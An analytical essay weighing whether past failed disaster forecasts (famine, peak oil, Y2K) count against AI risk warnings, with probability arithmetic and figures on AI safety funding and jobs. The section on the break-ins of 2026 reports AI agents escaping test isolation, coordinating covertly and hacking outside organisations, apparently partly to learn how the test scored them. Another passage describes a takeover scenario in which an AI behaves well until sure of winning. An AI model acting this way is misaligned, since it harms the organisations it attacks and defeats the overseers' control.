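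Immigration was a harder choice. Once fertility had fallen, a group that wanted to stop American population growth soon had to ask for fewer immigrants. ZPG proposed in the 1970s to cut legal immigration from about 400,000 a year to 150,000 by 1985. Late in the decade, the board members most interested in immigration left to found the Federation for American Immigration Reform (FAIR). One of them was John Tanton, who had also served on the Sierra Club's population committee. FAIR later spun off the Center for Immigration Studies. *Forsaking Fundamentals* therefore gives the view of the branch of the population movement that lost the argument among environmentalists.

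Concern for human rights had the most influence in the 1990s. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, women's groups objected to naming population as a cause of environmental damage, and the final declaration barely mentioned population. Hodgson and Watkins think environmentalists gave way because they did not want to alienate feminists, or colleagues in poorer countries who blamed overconsumption by the rich. Beck and Kolankiewicz describe the same events as a victory for left-wing activists, who had thought since 1970 that unfair economic systems caused environmental damage.

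British environmentalists also dropped population control in the mid-1970s, although abortion had been legal in Britain since 1967 without a fight on the American scale, and in most years of the decade more people left the country than arrived. Herring says this happened after population control became associated with the coercive ideas of right-wing writers such as Garrett Hardin. Falling birth rates and dislike of coercion, which both countries shared, are therefore likelier general causes than abortion and immigration. Those two issues probably made the subject harder to revive in the United States.

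Beck and Kolankiewicz do not list Ehrlich's failed forecast among their reasons why groups lost interest in population. Most groups had lost interest long before the forecast's last date passed.

They think the change seriously harmed the environmentalists' cause, and give an invented example. If 10,000 people each cause 10 units of pollution and the safe total is 70,000, each person must cut down to 7 units. If the population also grows by 30%, the limit falls to about 5.4. They also calculate that population growth accounted for 93% of the rise in US energy use between 1970 and 1990. That share is so high because energy use per person barely rose after the oil shocks, so it doesn't show that population would have been easier to change. Limiting immigration also reduces population only in the country that migrants would have moved to. That may ease local sprawl, but it affects global problems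 such as climate change only to the extent that migrants consume more after moving.

Herring reports that in Britain, Friends of the Earth uncritically adopted the older Conservation Society's definition of the environmental problem. Local branches of the two groups often worked together, and the society's meetings gave future activists practice. Walt Patterson, for example, spoke to student members in Cambridge in 1970 and began working for Friends of the Earth in 1972, where he helped build a movement against nuclear power.

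### The Sierra Club votes on immigration

The clearest attempt to capture an allied cause took place inside the Sierra Club, though the two sides disagreed about who was attempting it. The Sierra Club's *Population Control and Immigration* acknowledges that the club's national policy from 1989 to 1996 was to greatly limit immigration. In February 1996 the board voted to take no position on immigration, according to the Center for Immigration Studies' *Immigration and the Sierra Club*. Members who disagreed collected enough signatures to put the question to a vote of the whole membership in 1998.

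High Country News' *Give me your tired, your poor, your huddled masses* describes the two options in the Sierra Club's vote on immigration. Under one, the club would push for lower immigration. Under the other, it would stay neutral and work on the causes of world population growth, such as poor access to birth control and unequal treatment of women. The Los Angeles Times' *Immigration Vote Divides Sierra Club* put the likely cost of the election at $350,000. Neutrality won by 60.1% to 39.2%, according to the newspaper's *Sierra Club to Remain Neutral on Immigration*.

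Only 78,069 people voted, about 15% of members. Just over 39,000 of them, between 7% and 8% of the membership, could therefore have set the policy of one of the country's most influential environmental groups. Both sides knew that low turnout makes a large organisation an attractive target for anyone with a committed following.

The restrictionists tried again in 2004 by running candidates for the board, including Richard Lamm, a former governor of Colorado. Thirteen former club presidents signed a letter warning that the club faced the most serious threat in its history, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Hostile Takeover*. The centre, a civil rights group that tracks extremists, actively opposed the slate. Its co-founder Morris Dees ran for the board only to urge members not to vote for three of the candidates (Southern Poverty Law Center, 2004). The slate's supporters accused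 the club's staff of trying to intimidate voters (The Washington Times, 2004).

This time nearly 23% of 757,000 members voted. Grist's *Sierra Club Members Reject Immigration-Focused Candidates* reported that the candidates backed by the leadership received more than 100,000 votes each, and the strongest challenger just under 16,000. The challenger's total was about half the roughly 30,600 votes cast for lower immigration in 1998, although turnout had more than doubled. Some members may have wanted lower immigration without trusting these candidates, but the publicity had brought out many more opponents than supporters. Members voted for neutrality again the next year. The Los Angeles Times' *Sierra Club Members Vote to Stay Neutral in the Immigration Debate* reported that a leader of the losing side said the club's hierarchy had outspent his group 20 to 1.

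The restrictionists could correctly say that they were defending the club's 1969 goal, but the policy of greatly limiting immigration was only seven years old when the board dropped it. *The Sierra Club and Immigration Policy* (2016), a scholarly critique of the 1998 vote, faults the restrictionists for failing to distinguish themselves from groups with much broader aims, which left them open to charges of racism. It faults their opponents for refusing to acknowledge immigration's contribution to population growth, which the critique puts at 30%.

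The club continued some work on population. Truthout's *Population and Environment* describes a later "population justice" campaign in which it joined the International Women's Health Coalition and others to seek more money for family planning. In 2013 the board gave up its neutrality on immigration and endorsed a path to citizenship.

### Peak oil and climate activism

Energy Bulletin was one of the two most influential peak-oil websites, along with The Oil Drum. Post Carbon Institute, a think tank that had also started with peak oil, took it over and renamed it Resilience.org around the start of 2013. The site also began to cover a wider range of subjects. Greer complained on Resilience in 2016 that the site had replaced careful assessments of energy supplies with uncritical enthusiasm for "vaguely green causes". He thought the institute, apart from giving Richard Heinberg a platform, had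 become one more liberal environmental group among many.

Greer had heard that the institute got its money from wealthy donors, and he suspected that they fund only activism that does not threaten them. He doesn't show that any donor asked for the change. A simpler explanation is that American oil output was rising fast by 2013, so a site about shortages had less and less to report. The Oil Drum kept to its subject and stopped publishing that year. The editors of Resilience.org also published Greer's attack on their own site, so they had not closed the debate.

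Whether the peak oil movement helped climate activism depends partly on which remedies its supporters wanted. Many of them drove less, insulated their homes and supported local food and renewable energy, all of which reduce emissions. The Transition Towns, local groups that began in Britain, prepared for oil shortages and climate change together, so they could continue without the oil forecast. Greer notes that their original strategy was to get town councils to adopt plans in advance for a time when nobody could ignore peak oil. That time never came, and by 2016 he thought the American branch was stuck.

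Other remedies for an oil shortage would have worsened climate change. Hirsch's 2005 report to the US Department of Energy recommended making liquid fuel from coal and extracting more oil from tar sands. Without carbon capture, fuel from coal causes roughly twice the emissions of ordinary petrol.

The forecast could also make climate change seem less urgent. In 2003 Anders Sivertsson, Kjell Aleklett and Colin Campbell argued that there was too little oil and gas left for the worst official warming scenarios. Climate researchers replied that there was plenty of coal. Burning the 1,000 billion barrels of oil that Campbell and Laherrère thought remained would release about 430 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 11 years of the world's present emissions from fossil fuels. Burning the known coal reserves would release about five times as much. An oil shortage was therefore a reason to expect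 lower emissions only if people did not burn coal instead.

Nobody has counted how many peakists moved into climate work, or how many climate activists were distracted by peak oil. Both effects were probably small, because the peakists were few and governments mostly ignored them.

### Side benefits of Y2K

Defenders of the Y2K effort often say that it left computing in better shape. Fourcultures' blog post *That was the Y2K that wasn’t* observes that most favourable coverage dwelt on such unexpected benefits instead of showing that the repairs had averted a disaster. Such benefits could be real even if the alarm was exaggerated, but they have to be weighed against what else the money would have bought. Many firms postponed other software projects to pay for the repairs.

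Some people credit Y2K work with preparing organisations for emergencies, especially the attacks of 11 September 2001. This is plausible, since companies had listed their systems, written emergency procedures and arranged backup sites. The New York Stock Exchange reopened on 17 September, after four lost trading days. But congressional auditors reported in 2003 that some financial firms had backup sites so close to their main offices that the attacks put both out of use. Y2K planners had mostly prepared for software failures rather than damage to buildings.

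Preparations for Y2K also did little against other software faults. In August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, partly because alarm software in an Ohio control room had stopped working and the operators did not know. Y2K testers had been looking for date errors, and this was a different kind of fault. Measuring the benefit properly would require comparing how quickly well-prepared and badly prepared firms recovered from the same emergency, and no such comparison seems to exist.

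There is better evidence on what the spending did for companies. Mark Anderson, Rajiv Banker and Sury Ravindran studied large American firms that had disclosed their Y2K costs. They reported in *Management Science* in 2006 that firms that spent more tended to have higher stock market values and higher later earnings. Many of them may have used the deadline to buy better systems, which would explain this. But well-run, growing firms may also have been more willing to spend, and the study could not rule that out because spending was not randomly assigned.

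Outsourcing to India is easier to examine because the industry published yearly figures. India's software exports were about $130 million in the year to March 1991, about $730 million in 1995–96 and about $4 billion in 1999–2000. They grew about 41% a year before the main rush of date repairs and about 53% a year during it. If growth had stayed at 41%, exports in 1999–2000 would have been about $2.9 billion, so the faster growth added about $1.1 billion, a little over a quarter of that year's exports.

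That quarter is only a rough estimate of Y2K's contribution. The internet boom also raised demand for programmers in those years, which would make the estimate too high. But growth usually slows as an industry gets bigger, so exports without Y2K might have fallen short of $2.9 billion, which would make it too low. Exports also kept growing fast after the repairs ended. Indian firms may have kept the customers they won through Y2K work, or those customers may have wanted cheaper programmers all along. Distinguishing these explanations would take records of which American companies first hired Indian firms for Y2K work and what they bought afterwards, because national totals don't show this.

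## Whether past failed warnings count against AI risk warnings

People who doubt the warnings about AI often point to predicted famines, oil shortages and computer breakdowns that never came.

1. Past forecasts that technology would bring catastrophe have failed.
2. Warnings about AI belong to the same class of forecast.
3. So the warnings about AI will probably fail too.

Insurers reason in much the same way when they set a price for a new driver. They take a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, and look up the share that ended in an accident, called the base rate. This works well when somebody has counted the whole class and the new case resembles the old ones, but both conditions are in doubt for AI.

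Many people argue from past failed warnings in a form too loose to test. According to algon33's *the doomers were right*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI to fears about coffee. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong".

### Better versions of the argument

Ben Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium explains why frightening forecasts would win followers even if none were true. Intellectuals first describe something that would end civilisation if it went far enough, such as extreme warming or worldwide fallout, and they are usually right within their stated assumptions. Some then vividly describe how it could happen within a decade or two, which requires looser assumptions. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat these scenarios without the caveats. The public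 loses interest after twenty or thirty years, without anyone declaring the danger over.

Landau-Taylor thinks every such forecast leaps from the claim that a disaster is possible to the claim that it is coming soon. For AI, he cites a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on when AI would transform the world. Cotra acknowledged assuming a "relatively unrealistic path" because it was simpler to analyse.

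If Landau-Taylor is right that people want stories in which industry destroys the world, the fear of AI would have spread whether or not AI is dangerous, so its popularity is poor evidence of danger. The danger could still be real, and he doesn't claim otherwise. He wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits.

The political scientist John Mueller relies more on the historical record. His paper *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) collects failed forecasts of war. The American ambassador Joseph Grew thought a future war with the Soviet Union was as certain as anything in the world, and in 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that nothing could prevent a strategic nuclear war. The Cold War then ended with almost no fighting, which Mueller takes as a sign that societies can restrain a dangerous invention once they decide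 to. He adds that people who warn about AI have been more careful than Morgenthau. They give a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, so they could still claim to have been 90% right if everyone is alive in 2036.

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Ehrlich with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had just written in *Time* that the most likely result of building superhuman AI is that everyone dies. The essay makes two charges that deserve an answer. One is that people who act on a false alarm do harm, as governments did in India and China. The other is that Yudkowsky has never given a date by which he would admit he was wrong.

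### Which warnings people count

The main objection to using past failed warnings as evidence comes from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. He points out that anyone who looks for failed warnings will find some. Suppose history contains 200 warnings of disaster. If 95% of them failed, there are 190 failures, and if only half failed, there are still 100. A sceptic could easily list ten in either case, so the list is almost no evidence of which failure rate is correct.

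Alexander replies with cases in which people worried too little, including tobacco, leaded petrol, the painkiller OxyContin and the tension in Europe before the First World War. Writers on his own side of the AI risk debate like to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. Alexander concedes that this single case proves about as little as the coffee example.

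His counter-examples are hand-picked too, and some of them are a poor match. Scientists measured the harm from tobacco and lead over decades as it occurred, but nobody can measure the harm from a single predicted disaster until it happens.

Ozone depletion is a better match. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up into the stratosphere. Sunlight would break them apart there and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers dismissed this as speculation. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica disappeared each spring, far more than models had predicted. Governments agreed to cut CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and later agreed to end it.

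In 2009, atmospheric scientists led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol and found that about two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been lost by 2065. In reality, chlorine levels have fallen and the ozone layer has begun to recover. The disaster was averted, and the evidence for that is better than for Y2K because scientists have measured both the cause and the effect for decades. The remedy was also fairly cheap, since chemical companies could make substitutes.

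Will Petillo tallies four expert-backed warnings in *Memetic Judo #1*, an online guide to answering this argument. He counts the predicted population famine as false, ozone as averted, climate change as probably mostly averted, and nuclear war as averted so far. He concludes that warnings with wide expert support usually describe real threats. But he was working from memory with only four cases, and Mueller would dispute the verdict on nuclear war. Nobody can show that such a war would have happened without the efforts to prevent it.

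The interwar forecasts of another great war were right that it would come but overstated how destructive it would be. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attack. Clement Attlee, then in the Labour opposition, said much the same in a disarmament debate that year. The war began seven years later, and Landau-Taylor estimates that it killed about 7% of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which armies fought with pikes and muskets. British officials had feared that bombing would kill about 600,000 people in the first two months, but it killed about 60,000 in Britain in the whole war.

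Baldwin was therefore right that a terrible war was coming and wrong that it would end civilisation. Similarly, conventional crude oil peaked roughly when Campbell and Laherrère forecast, and society carried on. If AI follows this pattern, it will become very powerful at about the time the warners expect and do serious damage, but fall far short of causing extinction. That would be little comfort, since a Londoner who ignored Baldwin in 1932 because he exaggerated would have been less prepared for the bombing of 1940 than one who believed half of what he said.

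A fair base rate requires a list of forecasts compiled by someone who doesn't know the outcomes. For example, a researcher could list every forecast of mass death that a national science academy endorsed between 1920 and 2000, and have other people judge how each turned out. Alexander thinks showing which kind of mistake is more common is somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle".

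### Why no extinction appears in the record

If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Suppose people had warned about ten technologies, each with a 1% chance of killing everyone. Humanity would survive all ten in about 90% of possible histories. If each had a 30% chance, humanity would survive all ten in about 3%. In both cases, any surviving historians would find ten warnings and no extinction. Philosophers disagree about whether our survival should still make us favour the 1% figure.

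The objection that nobody would survive to record a correct extinction warning covers fewer cases than it seems to. Billions of people would have survived the famines Paul Ehrlich predicted, the collapse peak oil theorists predicted, or a Y2K breakdown, so the failure of those predictions is ordinary evidence about how reliable such forecasters are. Catastrophes short of extinction also leave records, as the Black Death did after killing at least a third of Europe. If new technologies often came close to killing everyone, a few of them should have killed a tenth or a quarter of humanity, but none has killed on that scale.

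People who fear AI answer that an AI able to overpower humanity would have a reason to behave well until it was sure of winning, so no medium-sized disaster would come first. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows this plot. In its darker ending, the AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. The argument is coherent, but it also removes one of the few ways the forecast could look wrong before the predicted catastrophe.

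### What ten failures imply about the next warning

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating the chance of an event from a short record. If it has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens next time is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

If none of ten past warnings came true, the chance for the next is (0 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 8%.

The rule starts from the same assumption as the listener judging an unknown forecaster, that every success rate p is equally likely. A rate of p produces ten failures in a row with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, so low rates become more credible after ten failures, but only a rate of 1 is ruled out. The average of p, weighted by that probability, is (1/132)/(1/11) = 1/12.

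The track record of past warnings depends heavily on which cases are included. A warning about a disaster that was averted should count as a success when deciding whether to take later warnings seriously, because the danger was real.

| Warnings counted | Real dangers among them | Estimate for the next warning |
|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich's famine, the peakists' collapse, the Y2K collapse | 0 of 3 | 20% |
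| Ten failures | 0 of 10 | 8% |
| Fifty failures | 0 of 50 | 2% |
| Ten failures, plus ozone and another great war | 2 of 12 | 21% |

The starting assumption matters even more than the count. Laplace's rule begins at 50%, which is high for a claim that everyone will die. Someone might instead start at 1% and hold that estimate as firmly as if they had already seen 98 warnings fail. Ten more failures would then lower it only to 0.9%. The ten historical cases should hardly change the mind of anyone who started with a firm view.

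The rule also treats the cases as alike and the success rate as constant. Landau-Taylor himself accepts that technology's destructive power has steadily grown, so a record that starts in 1918 may understate the present danger. Most of the ten warnings would have been about famine or collapse, so the 8% is the chance that a warning of this general kind comes true, which isn't the same as the chance that AI kills everyone.

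An 8% chance of disaster means it probably won't happen, but that may still be high enough to justify acting, just as a small chance of fire is reason enough to buy insurance. A precaution that cuts the risk from 8% to 7% is worth up to 1% of the loss, which is tens of millions of lives if the disaster would kill billions.

Pessimists Archive reasonably replies that precautions can do great harm themselves. It argues that slowing AI would kill people whom AI-discovered drugs could have saved, and notes that Yudkowsky wants governments to be ready to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. An 8% chance easily justifies testing AI systems and keeping them away from other people's computers, because those measures have few downsides. It makes a much weaker case for airstrikes, which could start a war. The population campaigners went wrong in India partly because they didn't count the harm their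 remedy would do if the forecast was wrong.

Mueller's complaint about the 10% forecast is also correct as far as it goes. Surviving until 2036 wouldn't settle whether the forecast was right. Suppose an observer thinks the true chance of extinction by 2036 is equally likely to be 10% or zero. If humanity survives until then, the observer should still give the 10% view a 47% chance of having been right.

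By the same arithmetic, past failures count only slightly against a 10% forecast. If ten independent disasters each have a 10% chance of happening, there is about a 35% chance that none of them happens. If each has a 90% chance, the chance that none happens is one in ten billion, so the record counts heavily against people who claim near-certainty, as Ehrlich and Morgenthau did and as Yudkowsky comes close to doing.

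### How AI forecasts compare with the earlier ones

| | Overpopulation | Peak oil | Y2K | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1970s, later the 1980s as well | Mostly 2005–2010 for the peak | 1 January 2000 | Late 2020s to mid-century |
| Main assumption | Farmers could not keep up with births | High prices would not bring enough new oil | Unrepaired systems would fail together | AI will overtake people and escape their control |
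| Who warned | An expert on butterflies, with some support from farm scientists | Petroleum geologists, then lay followers | Programmers and firms that sold repairs | AI researchers, company staff, philosophers and bloggers |
| Evidence before the date | Harvests and birth rates, mostly against | Output and prices, first for and then against | Tests, which showed real faults in large systems and few in chips | Growing abilities and some misbehaviour, but no catastrophe |

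AI forecasts don't agree on a date. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) that, under a demanding definition of AGI, its median expert expects it in 2050, if it arrives before 2100. In July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. The *AI 2027* team thought 2027 the single most likely year, but the dates by which its members gave AGI an even chance of arriving ranged from 2028 to 2032.

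In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) holds the team to the earliest of these dates, observing on 23 November that 2027 was about six weeks away. But 2027 was the team's most likely year for building AGI, and the deaths in their scenario come in 2030, so surviving 2027 would not contradict it. The end of 2032 is a fairer test, because every member of the team thought AGI at least as likely as not by then. A failure to build AGI by then would still be little evidence against a forecast of AGI in 2050.

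Estimates of the danger itself often have no date. According to Pinker, Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three, without saying when. Yudkowsky deliberately gives no dates. His main claim is conditional, that people will die if somebody builds superhuman AI, so it would be refuted if somebody built one and nothing terrible followed. But people already disagree about what counts as superhuman, so someone could still say that the real thing hasn't arrived yet. Someone who makes a conditional forecast avoids the embarrassment of moving a date in public, as Deffeyes had to do with peak oil.

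Landau-Taylor would give none of these dates any weight. He cites the forecasting researchers Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock for the view that collected predictions of something like superintelligence are uninformative. If they are right, nobody can confidently say that superintelligence is far away either.

El Louadi (2025) says in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rest on the same classic argument. He also says that both treat disaster as almost certain within a decade, which is too strong for *AI 2027*, given Alexander's odds. The shared argument has roughly four steps, and the percentages here are invented to show how the steps combine.

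1. AI becomes better than people at nearly everything within ten years (80%).
2. It pursues goals its makers did not intend (50%).
3. It gains the means to overpower people (50%).
4. Nobody stops it in time (50%).

Multiplying them gives 10%. That figure may be too low because the steps affect one another: a much more capable AI would be harder to stop. The argument has a similar structure to the peakists' chain from falling oil production to the end of industrial society. People can easily accept each step as plausible and forget that the forecast depends on all of them.

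The people warning about AI work more closely with their subject than Ehrlich did with farming. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* describes how the alarm of September 2026 began when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, called that figure "not unreasonable" on British television.

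Critics doubt that building AI qualifies anyone to predict what it will do to the world. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Prospect, laments how the news has constructed expertise on the subject. In a Georgia Tech news release, the public policy professor Milton Mueller (a different Mueller) says computer scientists often judge social consequences badly. But he adds that in four decades of studying information technology policy he has never seen any other technology hailed in this way. This sceptic is therefore conceding that AI may not belong in the usual class.

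Y2K suggests that insiders' warnings are more reliable when they have tested the systems in question. Programmers were reliable about bank systems whose clocks they had set forward and watched fail, but much less reliable about chips that nobody had tested. AI researchers have tested today's systems thoroughly, but the warnings are about systems far more capable than people, which nobody has tested.

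*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by a student of philosophy and religion, judges forecasts by their record. It notes that all 17 climate models in one review correctly projected warming and 10 matched the observed rate. AI researchers, by contrast, had a history of promising too much. In 1973 a British review by James Lighthill found that most people in the field were disappointed with the previous 25 years of work, and in 1992 Japan ended an $850 million project on advanced computers that had achieved little. The essay concludes that forecasts of AI doom are closer to religious prophecy than to climate science.

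That was a fair description of the field's first forty years, but more recently AI has often improved faster than most researchers expected. The failed promises were about what AI would be able to do, so they bear directly only on the first of the argument's four steps.

### The break-ins of 2026

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on computers by themselves. Science and Culture's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026) quotes *Wired* on a "rash of security incidents" this year in which groups of agents escaped containment and hacked into other organisations' systems.

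The largest known case took place from 11 to 13 July, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. At the end of July, Anthropic said its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

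These incidents support part of the warnings about AI risk. Capable systems cooperated to pursue a goal by means their makers had not authorised, and OpenAI needed a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents as the likely source. But the incidents are weaker evidence than they look, because the OpenAI and Anthropic agents were in tests of hacking. The companies had asked them to break into things, and the boundary around the test failed. Nobody has reported any deaths, or an agent trying to seize power.

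If AI progress has made the first step certain, the total in the invented figures above rises from 10% to 12.5%. If the break-ins also raise the chance of unintended goals from 50% to 70%, the total becomes 17.5%. That is a large increase, but most of the argument still depends on the last two steps, which have not been tested. It is therefore a mistake to treat every new ability as proof of coming doom, or to say that nothing has changed.

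Science and Culture says the break-ins should be handled through better industry practice and perhaps law enforcement, and notes that the nuclear industry has had security lapses too. It quotes Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, who says that AI is already causing harm and poses many real risks, but won't kill everyone by 2030. His position fits the interwar precedent well, because the danger then was also serious and the predicted ending exaggerated.

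The companies tightened their controls after the attacks, which also gives some support to Mueller's view that societies can restrain dangerous inventions. But if they did so because of warnings, those warnings may have helped prevent a disaster, in which case they were partly right.

### "They have been right so far"

Some people defend AI risk warnings by pointing to the record of those who made them. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Dylan Matthews, a former journalist, recalls attending an effective altruism conference in 2015 and writing in *Vox* that the movement's interest in AI might be a serious wrong turn. He now calls that view extremely wrong. People he met at the conference went on to shape the field. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote a widely read essay on AI in 2024, projected $520 billion of spending on AI infrastructure in 2026, and Matthews puts the likely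 total at $650–700 billion. Matthews adds that Cotra and another forecaster, Peter Wildeford, predicted the events of 2025 very accurately, except that they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn.

Alexander points out in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that sceptics have made failed forecasts too. In 2022 Marcus noticed that the language models of the time could not add one trophy to two. Pinker doubted that larger models would do better, but GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker also doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Alexander goes too far when he adds that an OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI has claimed this, but Science and Culture said in September that the question was still unsettled.

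Matthews works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, so he has a reason to want its judgement confirmed. He also picks his examples, a weakness the coffee argument shares, though he does mention the Extropians, technological optimists whose forecasts went badly wrong. To measure the community's record, someone would have to collect all its dated forecasts, including those of members nobody quotes now.

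Marcus is much harsher in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quoting the writer Casey Mock, who says the warners' forecasts have been "nearly without exception, wrong". Mock mostly means their expectations about politics. They expected officials to respond sensibly to careful arguments, but he thinks the warnings made the US government want the technology more. Marcus thinks claims that AGI was near were badly wrong and gave AI companies free publicity. Palladium similarly says that Yudkowsky's predictions helped inspire the people who founded the leading AI companies. If that is true, the warners were right about AI's growing abilities partly because they helped cause that growth.

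Mock's sentence is too broad to compare with Aschenbrenner's spending figures. But even an excellent record of predicting spending and test scores would mostly concern the first step of the argument. Many people who expect AI to make everyone rich predicted the same progress, so it doesn't show whether they or the people warning about AI risk are right.

The peakists had a similar record in the summer of 2008, when oil prices were at their highest and every step of their forecast tested by then had proved correct. The forecast failed at the next step, when high prices led companies to produce more shale oil.

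The equivalent step for AI is whether people can keep control of systems as they become more capable. Companies could provide evidence by publishing how often their agents exceed their instructions per million tasks, how serious each case is, and how long it takes to detect. If the rate rises as the models improve, despite the new controls, that will support the warnings in a way that test scores can't. If it falls steadily, sceptics will have better evidence than a list of past false alarms.

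## How AI risk careers compare with earlier commitments

Hardly anyone earned a living from the forecasts of famine or oil shortage, but reducing AI risk has become a profession, with salaries, training programmes and job boards. Its members therefore have more to lose if the forecast fails. How much more depends on how many of them have based their careers on that forecast and what other work they could do.

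### How concentrated the community is

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. By 2025 it thought that "most of the very best ways to have impact with one's career" involved making the arrival of AGI go well, so it told readers to expect no new articles on unrelated topics for the foreseeable future. It still kept its old articles online, listed some other jobs, and said that not everyone should work on AI. It also accepted that the causes it was leaving would become more neglected.

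One member of the movement replied that newer groups could not quickly replace the refinement and trust 80,000 Hours had built up over thirteen years, and asked for a separate AI organisation instead. 80,000 Hours answered that it had to choose how to use its existing staff and website, which did not reflect how urgent it believed AI to be.

About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. This estimate is based on the websites of 115 organisations and has errors in both directions. It leaves out academics who do similar work under another name, but it counts 25 people at one Cambridge centre, though only about a quarter of the centre's work concerned advanced AI. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, guessed that the people making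 AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, but 1,100 people would fill about three.

Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are expected to finish short research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as the whole AI risk field employed in 2025. These fellowships are the usual way into the field.

AI safety has also become a field in its own right, and it would probably survive if effective altruists lost interest in it. The 2025 estimate includes about 75 people at the British government's AI Security Institute and 50 at the European Union's AI Office, whose jobs don't require any connection with effective altruism.

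Opinion within effective altruism is spread more evenly across causes than the advice from 80,000 Hours. In the movement's 2024 survey, 35% of respondents called AI risk a top priority and 30% said the same of global health. Respondents would give about 35% of the movement's resources to long-term causes and global catastrophic risks, 37% to helping people now and 24% to animals. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025) reports that at least half thought every cause on the list deserved significant resources. The most engaged members favoured long-term causes more strongly and are probably the most likely to take jobs in them.

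Money is moving quickly towards AI. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it says it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. By comparison, it had committed just over $150 million to biosecurity so far that year, and GiveWell reports that Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in global health and poverty.

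AI's share of the total is harder to work out. Longterm Wiki, which is not a strong source, puts the funder's 2025 giving at over $1 billion, so AI would have received about a third. If both figures are right, AI alone will receive about as much in 2026 as all causes together did in 2025.

### What members put in and what they could take out

The Y2K programmers are the closest precedent for people who work full-time on a predicted disaster. Much of AI safety depends on skills as marketable as theirs. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said on its podcast in May 2026 that technical staff at the AI evaluator METR could earn huge salaries building AI instead. He also listed management, accounting and hiring among the field's main shortages, and people with those skills can work almost anywhere. A specialist in laws that apply only to superhuman AI would find it harder to change fields.

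How much the skills are worth also depends on why the forecast fails. If AI keeps improving without a catastrophe, the engineers may do well for some years. Todd compares them to bank tellers. Cash machines roughly halved the number of tellers each branch needed, but branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The total number of tellers rose for another twenty years and fell only after customers moved to online banking. He expects the skills that AI still lacks to gain value in the same way until machines can do nearly everything.

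If AI stalls instead, the comparison with Y2K becomes less reassuring, because safety researchers could lose their jobs, their donors and their best alternative employers in the same year. AI companies might lay off thousands of engineers, who would look for work at the same time as the researchers. Donations could fall too, because some of the expected money depends on the value of those companies. For example, Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, a pledge worth about $37.8 billion by one estimate.

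ZPG lost its members gradually, and the subscriptions of those who remained kept it going. An AI safety group that relies on one large grant could close as soon as the donor changes its mind. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that just over $200 million of its funding that year came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. If the total was close to $1 billion, Good Ventures supplied about four-fifths of it. Effective altruists lost a donor suddenly in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its founder's grants stopped.

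Coefficient Giving itself is better protected, because it also pays for malaria nets and pandemic work. Its AI grantees have no such spread.

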